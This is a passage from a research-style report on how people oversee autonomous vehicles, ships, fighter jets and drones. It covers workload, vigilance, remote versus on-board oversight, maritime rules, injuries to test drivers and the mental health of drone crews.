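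In a second DLR experiment, reported in *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, Walocha, Valerio and colleagues (2025) varied how often requests arrived and how complex they were. Frequent and complex requests led to more errors and slower work. But when requests were rare, people took longer to start on the next one after a break, and they performed worst on several measures when requests were both rare and complex. Walocha and colleagues think people with too little to do had disengaged from the task and were not ready for a difficult problem.

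In this experiment, heart rate and its variability did change with the frequency of requests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, since remembering digits and waiting for work are different kinds of load. The difference means that no single sensor reading measures workload in general.

If the software learns to resolve easy cases by itself, its requests for help may become rare and complex. A company can keep its assistants busy by giving each of them more cars, but this leaves less spare capacity for surges like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

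### How many vehicles keep a person alert?

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) tried to find how many vehicles a person should watch when monitoring is their only job. At Coventry University, 24 people watched videos of three, five, seven or nine simulated cars for 15 minutes at a time. They had to spot stuck cars and assign each one to an imaginary remote operator.

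Overseers had the best situational awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They could cope with nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often called for help when the car did not need it. Underload therefore led to too many interventions as well as missed ones. An unnecessary intervention takes up a colleague's time and could move a car that was right to wait.

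Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, explain some of these needless interventions. The longer a car stood still, the likelier monitors were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. More than half of the unnecessary calls happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The monitors had no view of the cabin, which a safety driver could have checked by turning round, and some began to suspect a fault.

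The border around a car's video normally turned amber once the car had stood still for ten seconds. When the researchers left this alert out, people intervened more often, both when help was needed and when it was not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help. The alert apparently reassured people by showing that the software had registered the delay. This avoids needless interventions, but it could also reassure someone when the software has misjudged the situation.

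Participants also relied heavily on the cars' messages. They sent help 92% of the time when a car issued a help request, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. The second figure includes many stops where waiting was correct, so it does not measure missed faults. Still, a monitor who mostly follows the car's messages adds little protection against mistakes the software has not detected.

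Coventry University describes five vehicles as enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. That number fits the experiment better than a real fleet. In the experiment, each car presented a situation that might call for help about every ten minutes, so even someone with three cars faced one about every 200 seconds. If real cars need help far less often, five might be too few to prevent boredom. The best number also depends on the job. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that one person could supervise more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an undue workload. But someone with a tolerable workload could still miss some of the robots' mistakes.

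Monitoring studies also often measure awareness rather crudely. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who watched for hazards to ground and aerial vehicles rated their own awareness after each trial. Such ratings cannot reveal a lapse of a few seconds, and people may not know what they have missed. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to slower work or longer sessions, where boredom would matter most.

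### Starting cold and changing over

Someone who has been in a car for ten minutes knows that a cyclist has disappeared behind a van, or that the driver behind is impatient. A remote assistant who opens a request sees only the current scene and has to work out how it came about. The next request may come from a car in another city, and the assistant must start again. Details remembered from one scene can cause confusion in the next. In DLR's experiment with the digits, people took between 32 and 51 seconds on average to resolve the three problems, even though they had practised each of them.

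Handing over a single machine causes a similar problem. The new overseer gets a briefing and the current readings but not everything the old one had noticed. Hobbs points out that the crew of a long drone flight may change several times, and that each transfer adds to the risk of an error or misunderstanding. Briefings and checklists reduce the risk, but they can't include hazards that nobody has recognised.

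The way control passes between stations also matters. In some systems, the first control station disconnects before the second connects, which can leave the aircraft without a pilot in contact for several seconds or longer. In others, both stations can send commands for a while, so the pilots must avoid sending them at the same time. Two safety drivers in a car can avoid these problems by parking before they swap seats.

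Handovers can also help, because they bring in someone rested who may notice what the previous person had stopped seeing, as when a fresh drone crew found the outdated lost-link procedure. A company has to weigh the decline in attention during a long watch against the loss of awareness at each change. Mackworth's half-hour watches suit his clock test, which required no knowledge of earlier events, better than a busy road, where a new overseer needs time to understand what is going on.

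### Does danger keep people awake?

The threat of injury does not reliably keep people awake, even at the wheel of an ordinary car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving Countermeasures Review Technical Report* (2022) estimates that drowsiness plays a part in 6% to 11% of police-reported crashes in the United States and 16% to 20% of fatal ones. These drivers could have died, and steering should have been more stimulating than supervising. Fear may persuade someone to pull over, but only if they notice how tired they are, and it cannot replace lost sleep.

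People also fall asleep when they should be supervising. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the federal road safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes dozens of cases of drivers falling asleep in the United States and Canada. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old told the authorities he had fallen asleep with his car in self-driving mode before it hit a police vehicle.

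These were private owners, without the training, schedules or supervision of a good test programme, but employed drivers can fall asleep too. In 2018 the technology news site The Information reported that a Waymo safety driver, alone in the car, had fallen asleep on a Californian motorway, apparently switched off the software by touching the accelerator, and hit the central barrier. Waymo's 2022 framework includes a second alert after the software hands over control, in case the driver has switched it off by accident.

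The cases show that danger does not keep every overseer awake. It may still have some effect, but the cases can't settle that, because nobody knows how many hours of supervision they represent or how often remote monitors fall asleep. Sleeping monitors may go unreported because passing motorists can't film them as they can a sleeping driver. Owners who trust the software may also feel that they are in little danger, in which case their sleep is better evidence of their trust than of how people respond to a risk they take seriously.

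The consequences of falling asleep also differ. If a remote assistant does not respond, the company can send the request to someone else while the car waits, but nobody else in the car can brake if a lone safety driver falls asleep. A remote monitor who is the only person watching a particular machine has no backup either.

No published study appears to have compared the same people on matched watches in a vehicle and at a desk, but the instruments to do so exist. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) measured blinks, heart rate variability, breathing and skin conductance, and tested reactions to trackside targets both in a simulator and on a real railway. Researchers could take the same measurements from safety drivers and remote monitors who each watch one car, with equal sleep, breaks and numbers of staged faults. The watches would have to last hours, because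 most of the decline that Mackworth measured came after the first 15 minutes.

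## What do ships and aircraft that can run with or without a crew show?

Robotaxis with and without a safety driver usually also differ in their software, their streets and their overseers' duties. A ship or aircraft that can run with or without a crew could remove most of these differences, because the same machine could do the same work with its overseer on board at some times and at a remote desk at others. Nobody seems to have used one to compare the two arrangements yet. Ship operators are moving crews ashore one post at a time and have mostly not yet moved the people who keep watch, and the US Air Force's automated fighter jets still carry a pilot.

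### Yara Birkeland's shrinking crew

The container ship Yara Birkeland sails between the fertiliser company Yara's plant at Herøya, in southern Norway, and the nearby port of Brevik. It started with a crew of five. In 2024 Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that supplies its automation, reported that the crew had fallen to three and would soon be two. According to Yara, the ship could by then leave the quay, cross to Brevik and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched.

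Yara wrote that the crew still moored the ship by hand while testing robotic equipment, but Kongsberg described robot arms as already doing the job. Without reliable arms, somebody has to be there to tie up the ship, however well its software navigates. The size of the crew is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight the software needs.

The chief engineer's post was an early candidate for moving ashore. Kongsberg Maritime, the group's shipping arm, explains that chief engineers already spend a lot of time monitoring automation and control systems. An engineer ashore can read many of the same alarms and gauges on a screen, but can't feel the heat or vibration of a failing machine, or smell it. A navigator would lose more information by moving ashore, because a navigator also looks out of the window.

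WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the shore centre received approval to cover one ship in July 2025 and two in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. The other two ships, Marit and Therese, are electric barges owned by the grocery company ASKO. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute involved in the work, reports in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* that by June all three were sailing without a chief engineer on board. The partners want to move the navigator ashore next and then the captain. Marit, which crosses the Oslofjord, still had two people on board who could take control.

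Moving the engineer ashore removed the danger, cut off some of the engineer's senses and tripled the number of ships each engineer oversaw, so nobody could tell which change mattered, even from a full record of the engineer's mistakes. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who worked the first three-ship shift, said it felt "almost like standing on the bridge", but that talking with the crews made the work possible. A technician who can ask someone on board to look at a pump or describe a noise has a much easier job than one who oversees an empty ship. The three-ship trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the post will work once the navigator and captain have left too.

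We can't yet learn from these three ships what navigators lose by working ashore, because their navigators are still on board. Evidence from elsewhere is also thin. *Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges* describes itself as one of the first empirical evaluations of ships that leave the bridge empty under certain conditions, such as clear weather on the open sea. It used a bridge simulator and interviews with eight experienced navigators.

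A ship can have an empty bridge while its crew is still on board. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports on a plan to try this on a very large ore carrier, but only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean. Researchers could give a navigator resting in a cabin and a colleague ashore the same screen and alerts, and compare how soon each noticed that something was wrong. This would be an unusually clean experiment because neither would see the sea at first, but only the navigator on board would be in danger if the ship hit something.

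### One shore crew for several ships

The Norwegian partners want each shore crew to oversee several ships at once. According to SINTEF, the crew sees only the most critical information about each ship during normal operation. If a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view. If several ships have problems at the same time, another remote crew takes over some of the work.

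This is closer to being a robotaxi's remote assistant than a navigator on watch. The crew can still notice something odd on the summary screen, but relies on the software to recognise most problems. The plan also requires a second crew with time to spare. Marit and Therese belong to the same small fleet, so fog or a network failure could affect both at once, much as the San Francisco power cut affected many Waymo cars.

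The two similar barges would also allow a fairer test than any robotaxi fleet has offered. Massterly could move the navigator ashore on one, keep the navigator on board the other, and switch the arrangements after a few months. It could then compare late interventions and missed alerts, provided each shore navigator watched only one ship, at least at first. The test would not separate the effect of danger from the effect of the view, but it would show whether navigators did worse ashore overall.

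### Japan's autonomous ships still have crews

Genbu, a 135-metre container ship that sails between Kobe and Tokyo, is further along in autonomous navigation but also carries a crew. Its builders designed it for autonomous operation from the start. ClassNK, a Japanese body that certifies ships, approved it on 26 January 2026, and commercial service began four days later, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026). The foundation funds and leads MEGURI2040, the programme behind the ship.

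The programme compares Genbu's automation to Level 4 on the scale for cars, but people are still on the bridge. Riviera, a shipping news outlet, calls the ship's voyages semi-autonomous and reports that the crew monitors its performance. On the programme's passenger ferry, Olympia Dream Seto, experienced crew stay on board and can override the system in an emergency, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*.

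Staff ashore watch the ships as well. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that in March 2026 a centre in Nishinomiya demonstrated remote support for Genbu and the ferry at the same time. The centres can send a new route, and the ship changes course to follow it. The article says there are no other examples of one shore centre supporting several autonomous commercial ships, although Massterly had begun its three-ship trial the month before. Norway has moved an engineering post ashore, while the Japanese centres help with navigation but have not replaced the crew on the bridge.

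When people oversee the ships both on board and from shore, each group can catch mistakes the other misses. That should make the ships safer, unless each group assumes the other is paying attention. Having both groups also makes the shore centre's contribution hard to measure, because the crew may correct a problem before anyone ashore needs to act.

### Where the captain may be

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships on 21 May 2026 (IMO, 2026). The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), so it does not apply to passenger ferries such as Olympia Dream Seto.

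IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) states that a human master should be responsible for a ship at all times, however automated it is, and should have the means to intervene. Several people may take turns as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if crew or anyone else is, "to ensure the safety of personnel and operations".

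This rule limits the order in which a company can shrink a crew. The engineer and the navigator can move ashore while the captain stays, but the captain cannot move ashore and leave a deckhand behind. The captain must therefore stay until the ship runs with nobody on board. The Norwegian plan to move the captain last fits the rule.

Some cases are less clear. Taken literally, the rule would require the master to come along whenever a mechanic boarded an empty ship to make a repair. But another chapter says people rescued from the sea should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to the remote centre, so the drafters evidently expected that some people might be on board while the master was ashore.

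The stated purpose of the rule is to protect the people on board and the ship's operations. The Code does not claim that masters take more care when they are in danger themselves, and it offers no such protection to the crew of a fishing boat that an empty ship might hit. For them, it relies on other safeguards:

- Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires.
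- They should have enough time to understand the situation before they take over a watch.
- The control for overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and immediate in effect.
- Only one location should be able to control the ship at any moment, and both ends should be able to see which one it is.

Under the manning rules, each ship needs its own document stating who must be on duty, and a centre that runs several ships needs a plan approved by every national authority involved. The rules do not set a fixed number of ships per person. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing that approval.

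The people responsible, on board or ashore, should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software without risk to the outcome. This requirement looks very hard to meet, because experience with cars suggests that people who watch reliable automation are often neither able nor prepared. Under the Code, companies should design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but the watchkeeping chapter does not explain how.

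IMO plans to make the Code mandatory on 1 January 2032, after several years of collecting data on how it works. If governments recorded where the overseer was during each incident, and how many hours ships sailed under on-board and remote oversight, IMO could compare the two using more data than any single company could collect.

### Fighter pilots who watch the software fly

The US Air Force tests artificial intelligence (AI) by letting it fly fighter jets that still carry a pilot. One is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always on board. On 3 May 2024 the software flew Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, through parts of a dogfight against a simulated threat. The Air Force said the flight controls "remained untouched".

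A newer programme, VENOM, has modified six ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The modified jets first flew in June 2026 to check that the new equipment was safe, and in July the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a flight under AI control. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that a test pilot handled the take-off and was ready to take over at any time. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) describes a test flight in which the pilot was alone in the aircraft.

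The pilot can start and stop the automation in flight. The Debrief reports that a switch toggles between the pilot's normal controls and the AI. This makes the pilot much more like a safety driver than like one of Tesla's safety monitors, because the pilot can switch off the software and fly the jet out of trouble.

The autonomous F-16 has safeguards besides its pilot. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, engineers use a simulator to check that the software cannot push the jet past its limits, whatever commands it receives. They also examine how to keep violent manoeuvres within what the pilot's body can withstand, a limit an empty jet would not need. Putting an overseer on board therefore changes what the software may do. A comparison between crewed and empty flights would have to apply the same limits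 to both.

The Air Force does not appear to have published how often safety pilots have taken over in either programme. One flight with untouched controls is weak evidence. A low number of takeovers could mean that the software flew well, the tests were easy or the pilots trusted the software too much. To tell these explanations apart, the Air Force would need to simulate what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did for its cars, and look for moments when the pilot should have taken over but did not.

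These pilots are meant to be in the cockpit only temporarily. DARPA expects the tests to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft under human command. As at the robotaxi companies, the overseer is on board while engineers trust the software least.

### One pilot in the air and one on the ground

Airliners normally have two pilots in the cockpit. In *Remote control*, an article for the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, Joslin discusses proposals to keep one pilot on board and put the other at a ground station. The ground pilot might back up several aircraft and would step in mainly in an emergency, for example if the pilot on board became incapacitated.

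The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected that remote pilots lack the full situational awareness needed to fly and land the aircraft safely. Joslin suggests giving remote pilots more cues, such as vibration, engine noise and the smell of smoke, partly because a pilot who would not be hurt in a crash might accept more risk.

Better cues would answer only part of the objection. A ground pilot who covers several aircraft may have to take over one they have not followed for the last hour, whereas a second pilot in the cockpit has been there since take-off. Satellite delay would make flying by hand difficult, so the aircraft would probably need to be able to land itself. But software that can land reliably without a pilot would also make the ground pilot less important. The proposal would still remove the everyday checking between two people who watch the same flight, which prevents mistakes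 long before an emergency.

The union's objection could be right even though the union has an obvious interest in keeping two pilots' jobs on every flight. The earlier experiments with cars partly support the objection, since people driving remotely rated their situational awareness lower and left the wrong distance to obstacles.

A pilot on the ground could help in the rare case where a pilot on board tries to crash the aircraft and a colleague in the cockpit may be unable to intervene. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps. Joslin thinks someone on the ground could conceivably have prevented this by disabling the controls on board and flying the aircraft remotely. But such a system would be an attractive target for hackers, and designers would have to decide whose commands the aircraft obeys when the pilot on board and the pilot on the ground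 disagree.

### Ten times as many aircraft lost

Military drones have crashed far more often than crewed aircraft. Hobbs gives several American rates, all per 100,000 flying hours.

| Operator | Remotely piloted | Crewed | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2015 | 4.0 (MQ-9 drones only) | 0.41 | Aircraft destroyed in accidents |
| Army, reported in 2013 | 49.3 | 4.4 | Reported accidents |
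| Customs and Border Protection, 2006–2010 | 53 (MQ-9 drones only) | Not given | Accidents |

The Air Force figures are the most reliable, because a destroyed aircraft is hard to leave out of the statistics. The Air Force lost one MQ-9 every 25,000 flight hours, compared with one crewed aircraft every 244,000. The Army believed its staff failed to report many drone accidents, so the true gap between its drones and its crewed aircraft was probably larger than the table shows. The border agency's drones had flown too few hours for a reliable rate.

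The two fleets differed in much more than where the pilot sat, so the higher accident rate doesn't show that pilots on the ground are ten times worse. Hobbs attributes some of the difference to components that no aviation authority had certified and to a lack of backup systems. An aircraft with no backup for a failed component may crash however attentive the pilot is. Poorly designed control stations also contributed.

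The missions differed too. An MQ-9 may circle over one area for most of a day, while the Air Force's crewed fleet includes fighters, transport aircraft and trainers. If accidents cluster around take-off and landing, measuring them per flight hour makes long flights look safer, and the gap per landing would be wider than tenfold. Other differences, such as flying from rough airstrips, could have the opposite effect.

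Commanders can also accept risks with an empty aircraft that they would not accept with a crew on board. They might send it into dangerous weather, or let it crash in open country instead of attempting a difficult landing near people. Losses from these choices aren't a sign that the pilot was careless, and losing an aircraft can be the right decision when the alternative is to endanger someone on the ground.

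Suppose, using invented numbers, that weaker equipment made losses three times as common and greater willingness to lose an aircraft doubled them again. Together these would account for a sixfold gap, leaving a factor of about 1.7 for everything else, including the pilot's location. Other numbers would leave a large effect of location or none at all, so the tenfold gap cannot show whether location matters, or how much, without measurements of the other causes.

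The change in accident rates over time is more informative. In the early 2000s, some remotely piloted aircraft had 30 to 300 times as many accidents per hour as general aviation (mostly private and business flying). By 2015, the MQ-9's loss rate had fallen significantly from earlier years. Its pilots were on the ground throughout, so causes other than their location must have accounted for a good part of the earlier losses. The 2015 comparison is more than ten years old and is not a reliable guide to the loss rate of today's drones.

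### What the person on board is for

An on-board overseer is hardest to replace where there is least time to correct a mistake. The delay of a satellite link can use up all the time a fighter pilot has to stop a bad manoeuvre near the ground. The same delay hardly matters to a ship in open water, where someone ashore could catch many of the mistakes a navigator on board would catch, if the sensors and the link worked. Docking leaves less time, and a navigator on board can see the quay directly.

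Repairs are a separate problem, because staff ashore can diagnose a fault but can't replace a broken pump. Kongsberg sends engineers out to Yara Birkeland from its control centre, which works for a ship on a short coastal route. Engineers couldn't quickly reach an ore carrier in mid-ocean, so it needs people on board or enough spare equipment to reach port. A fighter pilot can do little mechanical work in flight, so the reason to have one on board is almost entirely to catch errors.

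Legal responsibility is the easiest function to move, because it depends on rules. In 2024 Yara Birkeland had people on the bridge at all times because the law required it. The IMO Code would let the master of an uncrewed ship work ashore. But if the link fails, the master remains responsible even though only the ship's own software can control it.

The crew on a ferry or airliner also reassures passengers. Joslin cites many surveys in which travellers were reluctant to fly without a pilot on board. Remote overseers may not reassure them at first, but attitudes can change, as many people now ride in robotaxis with an empty driver's seat. Passengers will still need help during a fire or an evacuation, so a ferry company might keep crew on board even if staff ashore became just as good at catching the software's mistakes.

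## What harm do overseers themselves suffer?

A crash can kill an overseer on board, but most of the recorded injuries to robotaxi test drivers have come from hard braking, often without a collision. Remote overseers avoid these injuries, but their work can harm them through night shifts, what they see on screen and, in a war, attacks on their workplace.

### Injuries without a crash

In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported on injury records that employers had filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the records show at least 24 injuries to people testing Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, a contractor that employs testers for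 Waymo, reported 11 of these injuries in 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

Typical injuries were sprains, back pain and whiplash. Drivers who press the brake themselves can brace for the stop, but a safety driver often gets no warning when the software brakes. This may be why a stop that would only annoy an ordinary driver can injure a safety driver.

One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after a car braked for no known reason. At least two other hard stops also had no clear cause, so the software may have perceived an obstacle that was not there. Zoox's drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist. An internal fault can also shut down the whole automated system, which the industry calls a "nogo" event. One Zoox employee told TechCrunch that this can make a car brake extremely hard even at high speed.

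Overseers can also be hurt when the software acts correctly. SlashGear describes a Waymo that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off. In another case, a Waymo unexpectedly backed up, and its fast-turning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until the driver heard a crack. Keeping a hand close to the wheel helps a safety driver take over quickly, but it also puts the hand in the way when the software steers sharply.

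Gentler or delayed braking would presumably spare some safety drivers a sore neck, but it would put people outside the car in more danger. In Tempe, Uber's one-second pause before hard braking used up most of the time left to slow down for the pedestrian. Better perception would help both safety drivers and people outside the car, because the car would brake hard less often for things that are not there and could still brake hard for a child.

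Waymo responded that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said it takes injuries to workers seriously, that cars sometimes have to brake hard, and that the reported injuries were minimal compared with its millions of test miles. Zoox recalled its cars in 2025 after a federal investigation into abrupt braking, and says it fixed that defect. But its test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard, and hurting people, in July 2026.

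Passengers could suffer the same injuries, but employers report only workers' injuries to OSHA. A safety driver also spends whole shifts in the car, while a passenger may ride for 15 minutes. Even if each hard stop were equally dangerous to both, the safety driver would experience far more of them.

Some overseers are hurt in crashes. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 May 2024, a speeding car hit the back of a Waymo on a Los Angeles motorway, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. Waymo said the other car was travelling at about 86 mph. The safety driver took control and stopped on the hard shoulder, then went to hospital by ambulance with back pain. Waymo's federal report lists the injury as serious, while the highway patrol described both drivers' injuries as mild to moderate. The software doesn't seem to have caused the crash,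 and a more attentive overseer probably couldn't have prevented it, but one working remotely would not have been hurt.

### Why there is no injury rate

Twenty-four injuries could be a lot or very few, depending on how many hours the test drivers worked. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data Users Guide* (2024) gives the usual formula:

injury rate = number of injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

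The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. Employers record hours by workplace, not by job, so a depot's total could combine the hours of safety drivers, mechanics and office staff. Dividing the drivers' injuries by that total would make their job look safer than it is.

The injury rate for Transdev's safety drivers depends on how many miles they covered in 2025. At an average of 15 mph, 20 million miles would have taken about 1.33 million hours, and 11 injuries would be a rate of 1.7 per 100 full-time workers. If they covered only 5 million miles, the rate would be 6.6. The median for American taxi services is about 3.2, counting only cases in which someone missed work, had restricted duties or moved to another job. Supervising a robotaxi could therefore be safer than working for a taxi company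 or about twice as dangerous.

Figures for a single workplace can be misleading even when the hours are known. OSHA Lookup's *Zoox 385 FCB*, a third-party summary of federal data, covers a Zoox site in Foster City, California, where an average of 12 employees worked 21,771 hours in 2024. Two injuries or illnesses kept someone off work, for a total of 22 days. That gives a rate of 18.4, or 5.8 times the taxi median. But with only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 66, and the summary does not identify either person as a test driver.

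OSHA warns against calling a workplace the most or least dangerous solely because of its rate in these data. It does not check the injury counts and hours that employers submit. It also notes that recording an injury does not mean the employer was at fault or broke a rule.

The total of 24 probably omits some injuries. Only workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain industries have to submit descriptions of individual cases, so a small test site may report just a total or nothing at all. Pain that needs only first aid generally doesn't count unless it affects the person's work. According to OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data*, employers also didn't have to submit case details until 2024, long after Waymo and Uber had begun testing with safety drivers.

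Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose significantly as companies, Waymo in particular, tested in more cities and drove more miles. One would expect more injuries with more driving, even if the risk per mile stayed the same. Waymo and Zoox could show whether the risk itself rose by publishing the hours their safety drivers spent on the road. They could also then compare the injury rate with that of delivery drivers, who spend all day in traffic too but brake for themselves.

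### Beside the machine

A machine can hurt people nearby who are neither on board nor in control of it. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The Navy command involved blamed an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

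The accident threw the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy stopped the exercise to review its safety procedures. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, identifies BlackSea Technologies as the drone boat's maker.

A few weeks later, one drone boat stalled during another test off California. As officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The collision could have killed a technician if one had gone aboard to make repairs. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and software from another supplier.

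The towing accident shows that the person in danger may be unable to stop the machine. The captain presumably could not switch off the drone boat's engine, and whoever could was not necessarily nearby. A similar accident could happen on an airfield. The parked drone that jumped its chocks when control passed to another station could have hit anyone working in front of it.

Factories have long dealt with this danger by physically cutting off a machine's power before anyone works near it, often keeping it off with a padlock to which only that worker has the key. A tow crew could do the same with a drone boat's engine, which would protect them from a mistaken command, a software fault or an inattentive remote overseer.

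### Do drone crews suffer more than other pilots?

Most research on the mental health of remote overseers concerns military drone crews, especially in the US Air Force. Many of them fly armed drones over a war zone from a base in the United States. They are in no danger from the aircraft, but they may watch someone for days, fire a missile and then see the bodies in detail. A pilot in a fast jet, by contrast, usually leaves the area soon after a strike.

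Otto and Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the Air Force between 2003 and 2011. They looked at 12 mental health outcomes and adjusted the rates for differences between the groups. According to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013), the two groups had similar rates. Both had lower rates than people in other Air Force jobs, perhaps because the Air Force selects pilots partly for their health.

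This is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of working remotely, because both groups were pilots in the same service. But there were far fewer drone pilots, so the study could have missed a modest difference. If 6% of the pilots of crewed aircraft had received a diagnosis, the same rate would mean 43 of the 709 drone pilots, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 30 to 56. The study could therefore have missed an increase of up to about 30%.

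Medical records also include only people who sought help, and pilots have a strong reason not to, because a diagnosis can stop them from flying. Underreporting affects both groups, so it matters more for the absolute rates than for the comparison, unless drone pilots differed from pilots of crewed aircraft in their willingness to see a doctor. Many drone pilots in those years had previously flown crewed aircraft, so the two groups shared some experiences.

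A small Israeli study also found little sign of severe distress. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires to 41 drone operators aged 22 to 38, 78% of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level that suggests a disorder. But an average can hide a few people who are doing badly, and the study had no comparison group.

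Other researchers are more worried. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* concludes that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, and sometimes more common. PTSD involves intrusive memories, emotional numbness and constant alertness after a traumatic event. The review cites a study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. It also describes moral injury, distress at having done or witnessed something that violates one's own values.

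That figure is hard to compare with Otto and Webber's results. Army drone crews often work closer to the fighting than Air Force crews, so some of their trauma may come from danger to themselves rather than from what they see on screen. The comparison group is also "some combat troops" rather than pilots of crewed aircraft, who may have seen little fighting on the ground. Drone crews could have no more PTSD than other pilots and still have as much as a lightly exposed infantry unit.

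According to the review, PTSD without direct danger challenges the usual diagnostic criteria. However, the American Psychiatric Association's manual has accepted since 2013 that repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events through a screen can cause PTSD, provided it happens at work. Researchers disagree about how often drone crews develop the disorder.

Studies of pilots may also miss the people most affected. Intelligence staff who support drone missions watch the same high-definition video, and some have reported post-traumatic stress and fatigue. They don't go through the same selection as pilots, so we can infer little about them from a low rate among pilots.

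### Watching deaths and working nights

Drone crews often work long hours on rotating shifts, which could make them ill even if they never saw anyone die, and may explain the chronic fatigue among Predator crews. A pilot may also take part in a strike in the afternoon and be home with the children by evening. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, a study of British crews, describes concerns that long hours and blurred boundaries between military and civilian life worsen the effect of traumatic images.

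One way to separate these causes is to ask crews what bothers them. Chappelle and colleagues (2013) repeated a 2010 survey of Predator and Reaper crews to see whether their mental health had changed, and looked at the sources of stress that crews reported. In an Air Force survey that The New York Times covered in December 2011, crews mainly blamed long hours and frequent shift changes due to staff shortages.

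In the same survey, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, compared with 48% of the sensor operators on the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that carries no weapons. If killing were the main cause of this stress, fewer of the Global Hawk operators should have reported it. The two groups' jobs differed in other ways too, and operational stress is not PTSD. People may also find it easier to complain about the shift schedule than to admit that a strike troubles them. Still, the survey suggests that much of the everyday strain comes from how the Air Force organises the work.

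Researchers could also study different kinds of illness separately. The first comparison of pilots' medical records left out sleep disorders and fatigue. Kieffer and Stahlman, in *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes*, included them for both kinds of pilots and for drone crew who are not pilots, using records up to June 2019. A sleep disorder without other symptoms suggests that working hours are the cause, while recurring memories of a strike suggest that the cause is what the person saw. The distinction isn't perfect, because trauma also disturbs sleep.

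The best test would compare remote crews who take part in strikes with those who do not, on both rotating shifts and regular daytime hours. If crews on rotating shifts were equally unwell whether or not they took part in strikes, the remedy would be better schedules. If crews who took part in strikes were worse off whichever schedule they worked, they would need psychological support, and perhaps limits on how long anyone does the job.

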